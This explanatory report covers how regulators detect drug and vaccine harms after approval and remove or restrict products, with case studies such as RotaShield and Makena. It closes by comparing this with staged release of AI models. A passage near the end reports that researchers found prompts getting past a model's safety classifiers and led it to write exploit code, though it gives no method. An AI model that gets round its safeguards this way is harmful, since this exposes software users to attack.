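Reporting rates for severe skin reactions vary widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction, usually to a drug, in which the skin comes away in sheets. Only 4% of the 674 cases were reported to the national scheme. The same review cites an Australian hospital that had filed reports for 71.6% of its 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Under-reporting is partly due to doctors not knowing the rules. German doctors have a professional duty to report, but only 43% of general practitioners in one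 survey knew this, according to *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions*. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) note in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* that an earlier review had also strongly linked under-reporting to doctors' knowledge and attitudes.

The median underreporting rate of 94% cannot be used to estimate the true number of cases, because reporting rates vary too much. If doctors report 18% of cases, 20 reports represent about 110 patients, but if they report 2%, 20 reports represent 1,000. Many of the missing reports, though, would have described side effects that regulators already knew about. A scheme that misses most reactions can still detect a new one if a few doctors recognise it as unusual and report it.

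### Changes to the reporting systems in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the FDA began publishing reports of adverse drug events daily instead of quarterly. On 11 March 2026 it replaced FAERS, its main database for these reports, with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which also displays vaccine reports. The agency had been spending about $37 million a year to handle about 6 million annual reports in seven databases. It planned to bring reports on all the products it regulates into AEMS by the end of May, and expects to save $120 million over five years.

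Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the launch did not change companies' duty to submit reports. Faster publication also does not make reports more complete. TechTarget's *FDA begins publishing daily adverse drug reports for drugs biologics* points out that outsiders still had to file freedom of information requests for the written account of each case, which they often need to judge the cause. Giving the public immediate access to raw counts may also generate publicity and lead to more reports.

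From 2018, the EMA ran a pilot in which the makers of selected drugs screened the EudraVigilance database and notified regulators of any signal they found. By the end of 2025 they had sent 61 notifications, of which regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. The Commission's 2025 regulation ended the pilot and these separate notifications, but every company with a medicine on the European market must now monitor the database alongside its other sources. The EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) lets companies decide how often to check it, in proportion to the risk. When a European regulator finds a signal that needs more analysis, the authorities have 30 days to confirm it.

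In December 2025 the EMA started sending companies and national agencies automatic notices of how well they meet reporting deadlines, and introduced new software for finding safety signals. Reports from European patients fell by 11% in 2025, to 113,300.

### Searching health records

Regulators can also look for harm themselves by searching the records of patients who received a drug, which is called active surveillance. Because these records show how many people took the drug, regulators can calculate the rate of harm, which they can't do from spontaneous reports alone. In 2007, after Vioxx was withdrawn, Congress told the FDA to build a system covering 100 million people by 2012. The FDA began the system, called Sentinel, as a pilot in 2009 and launched it in full in 2016.

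Sentinel draws mainly on insurance claims, which record prescriptions, diagnoses and hospital stays. The insurers keep their own data but store it in a common format. The FDA sends them all the same program, and each insurer runs it and returns the totals. By 2014 the pilot had data on about 178 million people. But new records were still being added for only about 48 million of them, and older records can't include a new drug.

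The main difficulty is finding a fair comparison. People who take a drug are usually sicker than people who don't, so analysts compare new users of one drug with new users of another drug for the same condition, and match them on age, illnesses and other medicines. An early Sentinel analysis of the blood thinner dabigatran did not adjust for differences between the patients, and its result was later reversed. The drug had drawn many reports of bleeding after its approval in 2010. In 2012 the FDA announced that new users in the analysis had bled from the stomach or bowel 1.6 times per 100,000 days of use, compared with 3.5 for the older drug warfarin. When the FDA later matched more than 134,000 Medicare patients, it found 28% more of these bleeds with dabigatran than with warfarin, although bleeding inside the skull was about two-thirds less frequent.

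A Sentinel study also failed to find the rise in heart failure that a large randomised trial had found with the diabetes drug saxagliptin. The study included about 78,000 people taking the drug, but most stayed in it for less than a year, and doctors may have avoided giving the drug to patients with weak hearts. When a randomised trial and a records study disagree about a small increase in risk, the trial is usually more reliable.

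A self-controlled study includes only people who suffered the harm, and compares how often it occurred soon after they received the drug or vaccine with how often it occurred at other times in their lives. Because each person is compared with themselves, differences in sex, genes and long-standing illness do not distort the result. The design suits short exposures and sudden harms, but it can still raise false alarms. In late 2022, a vaccine-monitoring network run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) looked at about 550,000 people aged 65 or over who had received Pfizer's updated COVID-19 booster. It recorded 130 strokes in the first three weeks after vaccination and 92 in the next three. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time, but other large databases did not confirm the increase.

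Analysts often repeat the test every week or month as data arrive, which raises the risk of false alarms just as it does in trials. One common method compares the observed number of cases, O, with the expected number, E:

O × ln(O/E) − (O − E).

If eight cases occur when three were expected, the result is about 2.8. That would be significant in a single test, since eight or more cases would occur by chance only 1.2% of the time. But the threshold for repeated testing is typically about 3.5, so monitoring continues. If the count reaches 11 when 3.5 were expected, the result is 5.1 and the analysts investigate.

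### RotaShield, 1999

The FDA licensed the RotaShield vaccine on 31 August 1998 to protect infants against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea. In the trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 infants in the comparison groups had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Chance could easily explain the difference, but officials put the condition on the label and watched for it.

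By 7 July 1999 the American vaccine-reporting system had received 15 reports, and infants had received about 1.5 million doses. Intussusception normally affected about 51 in 100,000 infants a year, so the expected number of cases in the week after vaccination was

1,500,000 × 0.00051 ÷ 52 ≈ 15.

Only 12 of the reported infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, no more than would be expected without the vaccine. But doctors were probably reporting only some of the cases, and the reported illnesses were concentrated in that first week. If the vaccine had been harmless, they should have been spread evenly over the following weeks. Early data from Minnesota and a Californian health plan also suggested a higher rate among vaccinated infants.

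On 16 July, 319 days after licensing, the CDC advised doctors to stop using RotaShield until more was known. The manufacturer withdrew it in October. Investigators then compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 who had not. The odds of intussusception were about 22 times as high 3 to 14 days after the first dose, and a self-controlled analysis gave a ratio of about 29. The investigators estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated.

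The makers of the rotavirus vaccines RotaTeq and Rotarix each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants and found no increase in intussusception, a form of bowel obstruction. A later study using Sentinel, the FDA's safety monitoring system, covered more than 500,000 first doses of RotaTeq and found between one and two extra cases per 100,000, a risk too small for the trials to detect.

### Clots after two COVID-19 vaccines, 2021

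The EU authorised AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine on 29 January 2021, when about 12,000 people had received it in the main trials. If a harm affects 1 in 100,000 people, a trial with 12,000 vaccinated participants has an 11% chance of including at least one case.

Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine on 11 March 2021 after reports of blood clots. The European Medicines Agency replied that clots were no more common than usual, with 30 cases reported among nearly 5 million people vaccinated. That was correct for clots in general, which are common. But some people had a combination that doctors rarely see, clots in the veins that drain the brain together with low levels of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. Germany suspended the vaccine on 15 March, after seven cases of clots in these veins or related bleeding among 1.6 million people vaccinated, when about one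 would have been expected.

Laboratories in Germany and Norway soon found that the patients had platelet-activating antibodies, much like those in a known reaction to the blood thinner heparin. This gave doctors a test for the condition and a plausible cause. On 7 April the EMA listed the clots as a very rare side effect, after reviewing 86 cases, 18 of them fatal, from countries where about 25 million people had been vaccinated.

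The rates differed greatly between countries. Britain had counted 79 cases after 20 million doses, or about 1 in 250,000. Norway had five among roughly 130,000 people, or 1 in 26,000. Britain had started with its oldest residents, who turned out to be at lower risk, while Norway had given the vaccine mainly to younger health workers. British doctors may also have missed early cases because nobody had yet described the condition.

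American officials were already alert when similar cases appeared after Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which uses related technology. On 13 April they recommended a pause because of six cases, all in women aged 18 to 48. Clots in these veins affect very roughly ten people per million each year, so two or three cases would have been expected within two weeks of 6.8 million doses. Six is not far above that, but the low platelets made the cases stand out. A man had developed the same combination during the vaccine's main trial, but one case was not enough to establish a link. The pause ended after ten days, with a new warning.

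| Vaccine | Official action | Days from authorisation | Use by then | Cases known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotaShield | CDC advises doctors to stop using it | 319 | 1.5 million doses | 15 |
| AstraZeneca | EMA lists the clots as a side effect | 68 | 25 million people | 86 |
| Johnson & Johnson | US officials recommend a pause | 45 | 6.8 million doses | 6 |

The COVID-19 vaccines reached millions of people within weeks, which partly explains the shorter delays.

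### Why common diseases are harder

If a drug makes a disease R times as frequent, it causes (R − 1)/R of the cases among its users. For infants who fell ill in the second week after a first dose of RotaShield, R was about 22, so the vaccine caused about 95% of cases. For heart attacks in people taking Vioxx, R was about 2, so the drug caused about half. A doctor cannot tell whether Vioxx caused a particular patient's heart attack, and few doctors report such cases. Duijnhoven and colleagues conclude that spontaneous reporting can reveal rare reactions but not common illnesses that take a long time to develop. The EMA keeps a list of serious conditions that drugs often cause, so that its staff examine every report of one whatever the statistics show. The list leaves out conditions that are common in the general population, according to EMA's *Signal management*.

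Timing matters as much, because extra cases are easier to detect when they occur close together. Suppose a drug causes 100 extra cases of a disease among a million users, and the disease normally affects 50 in 100,000 people a year. If all the extra cases occur within two weeks of the first dose, investigators will count about 119 cases in that period where they expected 19. If the extra cases are spread over five years, investigators will count 2,600 where they expected 2,500, and chance often moves such a total by 50 in either direction.

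Health records help investigators count harms because they include cases no doctor thought to report. But larger databases do not remove bias. If people taking one drug are slightly older or sicker than people taking another, that alone can produce a 20% difference in heart attacks, and adding 10 million patients only makes the biased estimate more precise. Such differences could not plausibly explain a twentyfold rise in one week. To confirm a small increase in a common disease, regulators usually need a randomised trial, and a company already selling the drug has little reason to run one unless required to.

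## Required studies, restrictions and withdrawal

When a regulator suspects that a drug already on sale is unsafe, it can change the label, make the company run a study, limit who may receive the drug, or take it off the market. The FDA gained much of this power only in 2007, when Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act after the Vioxx affair.

The mildest step is a new warning. Under the 2007 law, the FDA tells the company about the risk, and the company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why the label should not change. If they cannot agree, the FDA can order the change, which it could not do with Vioxx. For the most serious risks, the FDA requires a boxed warning.

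Warnings help only if doctors act on them. In 1998 the FDA told doctors not to give cisapride, a heartburn drug, to people who had certain heart conditions or took certain other medicines. A year later, researchers checked the records of three groups of patients. In one group, the share of users who should not have been taking the drug had dropped only from 26% to 24%, and the changes in the other two groups were equally small.

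The next step is to require a Phase IV study. Before 2007 the FDA could generally only ask a company to promise one in writing (Mezher, 2017, *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*). The FDA can now require a study to measure a known serious risk, follow up a signal or look for a harm not yet seen. It can require a full clinical trial only if spontaneous reports, database searches and simpler studies would not answer the question.

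The FDA can fine a company that misses its deadlines without good cause. The fines are capped at $250,000 at first and can reach $10 million in a single proceeding if the company persists. Even $10 million is less than the $30 million that Prasad and Makary gave as the low end of a pivotal trial's cost, so a company could save money by paying the fine. The FDA can also treat further sales as illegal, but that would take the drug away from patients who may need it.

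### Thalidomide with an enrolled population

The 2007 law also let the FDA require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), a set of conditions for drugs whose benefits would not outweigh their risks if the label were the only safeguard. Thalidomide is sold under a REMS. It returned to American pharmacies in 1998 as a treatment for a painful complication of leprosy, and doctors now prescribe it mainly for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

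In 2023 the FDA approved a REMS for generic thalidomide. Only certified doctors may prescribe the drug, only certified pharmacies may dispense it, and every patient must enrol. The pharmacist needs a confirmation number for each prescription and may dispense no more than a 28-day supply. Every year the companies report how many patients took the drug, sorted by age, diagnosis and whether they could become pregnant. They also report the results of pharmacy audits, any prescriptions that broke the rules, and the outcome and cause of each pregnancy.

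Women who could become pregnant take two pregnancy tests before starting the drug, then test weekly for the first month and every two to four weeks after that, according to Mahesri, Sarpatwari and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in Use and Evidence of Adherence to Risk Evaluation and Mitigation*. British rules are similar, and *Information for Patients & Healthcare Professionals* (2025) adds that men taking the drug must use condoms if a partner is pregnant, or could become pregnant and is not using effective contraception.

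The REMS provides a list of patients, which Merrell never had. That list gives the number of people exposed, which is the denominator for the pregnancy rate.

The restrictions burden patients, who can lose access to the drug if they miss a test. This burden is easier to accept for thalidomide than for isotretinoin, an acne drug that also causes birth defects. New thalidomide users were 65 years old on average in Mahesri and colleagues' insurance records, whereas many young women take isotretinoin. The FDA (2026) plans to change the isotretinoin programme to reduce the work for patients, doctors and pharmacies, and has moved the start of the changes from August to 15 November. In 2025 it dropped the REMS for clozapine, a schizophrenia drug, because the required blood-test reporting was keeping patients from a medicine they needed.

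### Suspension and withdrawal

Most American withdrawals happen because the FDA asks and the company agrees. If the company refuses, it can request a hearing and keep selling the drug in the meantime. The health secretary can immediately suspend a drug as an imminent hazard, but has used this power only once, against the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. For vaccines and other biological products, the FDA can suspend the licence.

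### The European system

American regulators require a REMS only for selected drugs, but every application for a new medicine in the European Union must include a risk management plan. In it, the company lists the drug's known and suspected risks and the gaps in the evidence, such as how the drug affects pregnant women. The company then states how it will study or limit each one, and updates the plan as it learns more.

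The Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), which the EU set up in 2012, assesses safety signals for the EMA. Its members include experts from each country, independent scientists, and representatives of doctors and patients. PRAC can recommend anything from a label change to withdrawal. For medicines authorised across the EU, the committee that assessed the original application then gives its opinion, and the European Commission makes the binding decision. Having PRAC assess signals means that people who did not recommend a drug's approval review its harms.

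New medicines in the EU also carry the black triangle used in Britain, usually for five years. The triangle does not restrict who can take the drug.

The EU can approve a drug for an urgent need on incomplete evidence by granting a conditional authorisation, which lasts one year. The company has to apply for renewal every year until it supplies the missing data. In principle, the company therefore has to justify keeping the drug on the market, whereas an American approval has no expiry date.

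In practice, European companies have been no quicker. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* compared post-approval obligations for cancer drugs in December 2018, after a median of about seven years. In Europe, companies had met all the obligations for half of the approvals that carried them, but on time for only one, and they were behind schedule on the rest. In the United States, companies had met them for 13 of 17 approvals, five of them on time, though the FDA had released companies from some obligations and counted those as met. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* found that for nine of 26 cancer medicines, even the deadline for the last study was more than five years after approval.

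### How many required studies are finished

*Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks* (Moore and Furberg, 2014) followed the drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of the 85 post-marketing commitments, or 31%.

Newer counts are mostly higher, though they allow six to seven years and cover only required studies. The table's 2008 figures come from RAPS, its 2017 figures from Eglovitch (2025), *FDA: Majority of applicants complied with postmarketing requirements, commitments*, and its 2018 figures from FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*. "Released" means the FDA no longer expected the study, usually because it had become impractical or pointless.

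| Fiscal year in which the FDA required the study | Status in September of | Fulfilled | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2014 | 45% | 22% |
| 2017 | 2023 | 51% | 21% |
| 2018 | 2024 | 35% | 20% |

There is no sign of steady improvement. The pandemic may explain some of the drop for 2018, since it disrupted trials of all kinds, but 24% of that year's studies were still behind schedule in September 2024.

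Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*, reports the FDA's figure that 70% of open required studies were on schedule. That figure includes 616 studies that had not started and were not yet due to start. Of the remaining 1,020 open studies, 489 (48%) had fallen behind or stopped early.

A study can also be on schedule because its deadline was generous, as Jerry Avorn of Harvard Medical School points out in CenterWatch's *Nearly One-Quarter of Postmarket Trial Reports Were Late or Not Filed*. When the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021, it gave the company nine years to complete the follow-up trial. The company abandoned both the drug and the trial in 2024, long before the deadline.

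Some of the delays are short. The Kaiser Permanente Institute for Health Policy (2022) reviewed 474 studies attached to drugs approved from 2013 to 2016. About three-quarters of those due by the end of 2020 were late, but the late studies that companies had completed missed their deadlines by a median of six months.

In the most favourable count, Siebert and colleagues found that companies had completed 76 of 88 post-marketing trials for drugs approved from 2016 to 2023 (reported in Al-Faruque, 2026, *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*). The FDA requires about 300 new studies a year, so 88 trials over eight years are a small part of the total.

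*New Drug Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments in the US* (2022), a review of 27 articles as well as government reports, concluded that over half of finished studies gave doctors new information or led to regulatory action, such as a label change.

The FDA has not always known which studies were late. FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* reports that when a contractor checked the studies still open in 2007, the agency's records listed 63% as not yet started, but the true figure was 14%. A government audit in 2015 still found the tracking data unreliable, according to *FDA's Unimproved Enforcement of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*.

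By June 2022 the FDA had never fined a company over a late or missing study. Companies probably complete as many studies as they do because they need the agency's goodwill. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes drug law as approval regulation, in which a regulator requires tests and can refuse release based on the results. A company usually earns more from its newest drugs than from its old ones, so it has good reason to cooperate with the agency that will judge its next application. This incentive is weaker for a company that depends on one old drug.

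### From the first report to withdrawal

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched for every prescription medicine withdrawn from the market anywhere because of a suspected harm. Liver damage was the most common reason, accounting for 18% of the products, and deaths contributed to a quarter of the withdrawals.

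The median time from the first published report of the harm to the first withdrawal was six years. For drugs launched after 1960 the median was three years, but a quarter of them took eight years or more. Reports of harm have appeared sooner after launch in recent decades, but earlier reports did not lead to faster action afterwards.

Withdrawals appear to have sped up since 1960 partly because the search ended before the slow withdrawals of recent drugs could happen. A drug launched in 2000 could be counted only if it left the market within about 14 years, while one launched in 1950 had more than 60.

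Not every year of delay was a mistake, because for 71% of the products the best evidence before withdrawal was case reports, which are often false alarms. This share fell to 35% for drugs launched from 2000 to 2008, although there were only 26 of them.

Regulators also reached different conclusions. Only 43 of the 462 products left the market worldwide, while 179 left it in just one country. African countries withdrew the fewest products and usually took longer to do so than countries in Europe or North America.

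### Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. Its withdrawal is an unusually well-documented example of how slowly the FDA can remove a drug when the company objects.

The FDA approved Makena in February 2011 under accelerated approval, which is open to drugs for serious conditions that lack good treatments. The sponsor must show an effect on a measure reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, and then confirm the benefit in a further trial. Makena's first trial, in 463 American women, measured how many gave birth before 37 weeks of pregnancy. About 36% of the women on the drug did so, compared with 55% of those on placebo. The trial was not designed to show whether the babies were healthier.

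The confirmatory trial enrolled 1,708 women, mostly outside the United States, and its results came out in 2019. About 11% of the women in each group gave birth before 35 weeks, and babies whose mothers took the drug were no healthier. The company argued that the trial was too small because its participants had a lower risk than those in the first trial. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' rates of birth before 35 weeks ran from about 0.7 to 1.26, just excluding the 0.67 found in the first trial.

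The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal on 5 October 2020, a year after its outside advisers had voted 9 to 7 in favour. The company, soon to be taken over by Covis, asked for a hearing nine days later. The FDA took ten months to grant it. Disputes over documents, the choice of a new advisory committee and the questions it would answer took another 14 months. The hearing lasted three days in October 2022, and the final decision came in April 2023. Nobody presented a case until 24 months into the 30-month process, and the FDA caused much of that delay.

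According to *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023), Covis accepted that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit but pointed out that the two trials had enrolled different women. It identified 87 high-risk participants in the second trial who seemed to do better on the drug, and proposed limiting Makena to such women while it ran another trial. Some speakers added that preterm birth is more common among Black women, who would lose their only approved option because of a trial conducted mainly among white Europeans.

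The FDA's drug centre replied that Covis had chosen both the subgroup and a new way of measuring success after seeing the results. The centre applied one of the company's analyses to the first trial and did not find the same pattern. The drug had not worked better in Black women than in other women in either trial. Makena could also cause blood clots and allergic reactions, and one study had weakly linked the hormone to cancer in the children of women who took it.

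The advisers voted 15 to 0 that the second trial of Makena had not confirmed a benefit. They voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show that the drug worked, and 14 to 1 against leaving it on sale during a new trial. Several stressed that nobody had proved it ineffective. One of them, Ellenberg, said that even patients without other treatments do not need a drug that doesn't work.

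Covis also argued that it could recruit for a new trial more easily if Makena stayed on sale. Most of the advisers thought the opposite, and the patient representative said that she would find a way to get the drug rather than risk getting a placebo. Her answer is consistent with the slow recruitment for the confirmatory trial, which began in 2009 and took nine years.

Fortune (2023) reports that Covis gave in to FDA pressure in the last months, after repeated efforts to keep selling the drug. The company wanted to wind down sales gradually, but the FDA ended the approval at once. Doctors had already cut back on the treatment by then, and Covis itself said that use had dropped by 45% since the second trial was published.

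### The reform of 2022

Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. It must specify the conditions of the trial by the date of approval, and these can include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report their progress every 180 days, and failing to pursue the trial diligently is now an offence.

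The law also replaced the hearing with a procedure in which the company receives a written explanation, can meet with the commissioner or a deputy, and can appeal in writing, and the public can comment. The FDA has to convene an advisory committee only if the company asks for one and no committee has already considered the matter. Under these rules, the FDA could probably have skipped the second committee on Makena, since advisers had already voted in 2019, and saved more than a year. But the reform did not apply to withdrawals already in progress. It also sets no deadline for the FDA's decision.

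To rescue Makena's confirmatory trial, the FDA would have needed most of the participants to be enrolled by the time it approved the drug. The trial was already recruiting at that point, so an early start alone was not enough.

As of September 2024, 19 of the 113 open studies (17%) required under accelerated approval were behind schedule, compared with 25% of required safety studies and 41% of studies in children. The reform may have helped, but companies have always had more reason to finish a study when a drug's approval depends on it.

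### Two removals in 2025

Ocaliva, a pill for a chronic liver disease, went through almost every step a regulator can take. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2016 because it lowered blood levels of a liver enzyme. After some patients suffered liver failure, the agency added a boxed warning in 2018 and barred the drug for people with advanced cirrhosis in 2021. The confirmatory trial ended early with 334 patients. About 29% in each group had died, needed a transplant or become seriously ill, but some of those assigned to placebo had obtained Ocaliva from their own doctors, which made the comparison less reliable.

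In June 2024, the EMA recommended revoking Ocaliva's conditional authorisation. The company went to court, which delayed the revocation until late November. The FDA asked the company to withdraw the drug in September 2025, and the company agreed. Even with the lawsuit, Europe acted about ten months earlier than the United States, where patients kept taking the drug after it had failed its confirmatory trial.

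The FDA moved much faster against Ixchiq, a vaccine made from weakened chikungunya virus. It had granted accelerated approval in November 2023 because the vaccine produced antibodies. In May 2025, after reports of serious illness in older people, American officials recommended a pause for people aged 60 or over, and the EMA temporarily barred the vaccine for those 65 or over. Both lifted these limits that summer and added warnings. After four more reports of serious illness resembling chikungunya, the FDA suspended the licence on 22 August with immediate effect.

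Ixchiq stayed on sale in Europe. Differences in who needs the vaccine may help explain the disagreement. Chikungunya was spreading on the French island of Réunion, where vaccination could prevent many serious cases, whereas most American recipients were travellers with a small chance of infection.

### Early access and thin evidence

Defenders of accelerated approval argue that patients with a fatal disease cannot wait for complete evidence, and that regulators can remove a drug if later results are poor. Their best example is imatinib, which received accelerated approval in 2001 and turned a deadly leukaemia into a disease that most patients live with for decades.

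The strength of this argument depends on how fast removal is. Suppose that a drug would save 1,000 lives a year if it works, but that its side effects would kill 100 people a year if it doesn't. A confirmatory trial takes 3.5 years, the median in a count of 177 required trials reported by ConsultantLive. Early approval then saves 3,500 lives if the drug works. If it fails and leaves the market as soon as the trial ends, it costs 350. On balance, early approval saves lives if the chance that the drug works is above

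350 / (3,500 + 350) ≈ 9%.

If removal takes four more years, as it did with Makena, the number of lives lost to a failure rises to 750 and the threshold to 18%. If patients' access to the drug also lengthens the trial to nine years, the figures rise to 1,300 lives and 27%. A regulator could accept those odds for a drug like imatinib. But if the drug would save only 200 lives a year, the threshold is 33% with prompt removal and 65% with both delays.

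Prescrire objects that regulators have grown used to weak evidence, including trials that rely on indirect measures or never compare a new drug with the standard treatment. American figures support this. The Kaiser Permanente Institute for Health Policy reports that indirect measures supported 44% of approvals from 2005 to 2012 and nearly 60% from 2015 to 2017. The share of approvals with at least two pivotal trials fell from 81% in 1995–1997 to 53% in 2015–2017. Part of the change is due to an increase in drugs for rare diseases, for which large trials are impractical. But the FDA was accepting less evidence before approval while a large share of the studies it required afterwards ran late.

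Accelerated approval therefore seems justified when a disease is deadly, no good treatment exists and the confirmatory trial has enrolled nearly all its patients before sales begin. For drugs with modest benefits, Prescrire's argument is stronger, because taking a few years to withdraw a drug can cancel out the gain from early access.

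## How AI developers widen access in steps

Many AI developers use staged release, which means giving more people access to a system, or loosening its restrictions, in steps. American developers mostly decide for themselves what the steps are and when to take the next one, whereas a drug sponsor needs a regulator's consent to start trials and again to start selling the drug.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

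OpenAI set an early example of staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a program that continues any text a user types. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters in May, August and November.

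Each stage of the GPT-2 release offered a more capable model to the same unlimited public, so the release was more like the rising doses of a Phase I trial than the growing groups of patients in later phases. Between stages, OpenAI looked for misuse and outside researchers studied the larger versions. In November 2019, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also described a survey by Cornell University researchers in which people gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest model and 6.07 for the one with 355 million parameters.

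The small number of reports OpenAI received was weak reassurance. The company had published the models' weights, and anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own computer. OpenAI could not count the users or see what they wrote, so it could not calculate a rate from the reports. Holding back the largest model also worked only until someone else built one. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

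### The steps today

Developers now keep many of their strongest models on their own servers, where they can log conversations, change the safeguards and cut off access. The table shows the usual steps, though developers often skip or combine some of them. Outside testing may continue after launch.

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can measure | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees | Failures in everyday work, including long tasks | The developer |
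| Outside testers | Security firms, subject experts, government institutes | Dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards | The developer |
| Selected customers | Organisations the developer has vetted | Usefulness, and harmless requests that the safeguards block | The developer, sometimes with a government |
| A share of users | A small group, often chosen at random | Ratings and behaviour, compared with users of the old version | The developer |
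| General access | Anyone who signs up | Complaints, misuse and new ways around the safeguards | The developer, though a government may intervene |
| Release of the weights | Anyone who downloads them | Very little, because copies run on other people's computers | The developer, which cannot take the weights back |

Internal use can reveal failures that earlier tests missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused employees' access to a model built for long tasks after finding such failures.

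OpenAI sets out its procedures in its *Preparedness Framework* and its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Under the 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leadership decides. A drug trial's data monitoring committee is also advisory, but its members are outsiders, and the FDA can overrule the sponsor.

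In June 2026, White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a launch. The Information reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer". OpenAI agreed, but objected to making this the normal procedure. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company also wanted to learn whether its safeguards let legitimate users finish their work. According to Fortune (2026), an executive order that month directed agencies to create a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access. The FDA also has 30 days to review an IND, but it can forbid the trial.

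### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair such flaws before attackers had similar models.

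Project Glasswing admitted eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Within two months they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare, after each had met Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

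General access came a week later, on 9 June, when Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Glasswing partners could use Claude Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. Everyone else got Claude Fable 5, the same model behind a set of classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for risky requests. If a request concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looked like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model answered instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

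On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that it knew of no other developer that did. By 9 June it considered its own safeguards strong enough. It may have finished testing them in between, and it described those tests at length. But it did not state in either announcement what result would have been good enough, whereas a drug trial's plan sets the stopping boundary before anyone sees the data.

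Fable 5 was available for three days. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut out everyone. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards and led it to identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that such a narrow finding should not lead to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company later reported that weaker models could find the same flaws.

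The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stopped the Amazon technique over 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often.

The recall shows that a developer can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, whereas the FDA needed 30 months to remove Makena. The recall was also a response to a single early report, and the weaker models' results suggest that the report revealed little new danger.

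Anthropic continued to widen access to the less restricted version. In August it added Mythos 5 to a product that scans code for flaws, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In October it created three levels of access for security professionals. By the end of November, verified security teams in the U.S. public sector could use a newer version, Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

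### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped another model before it reached any customers. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the release because researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed it the same day.

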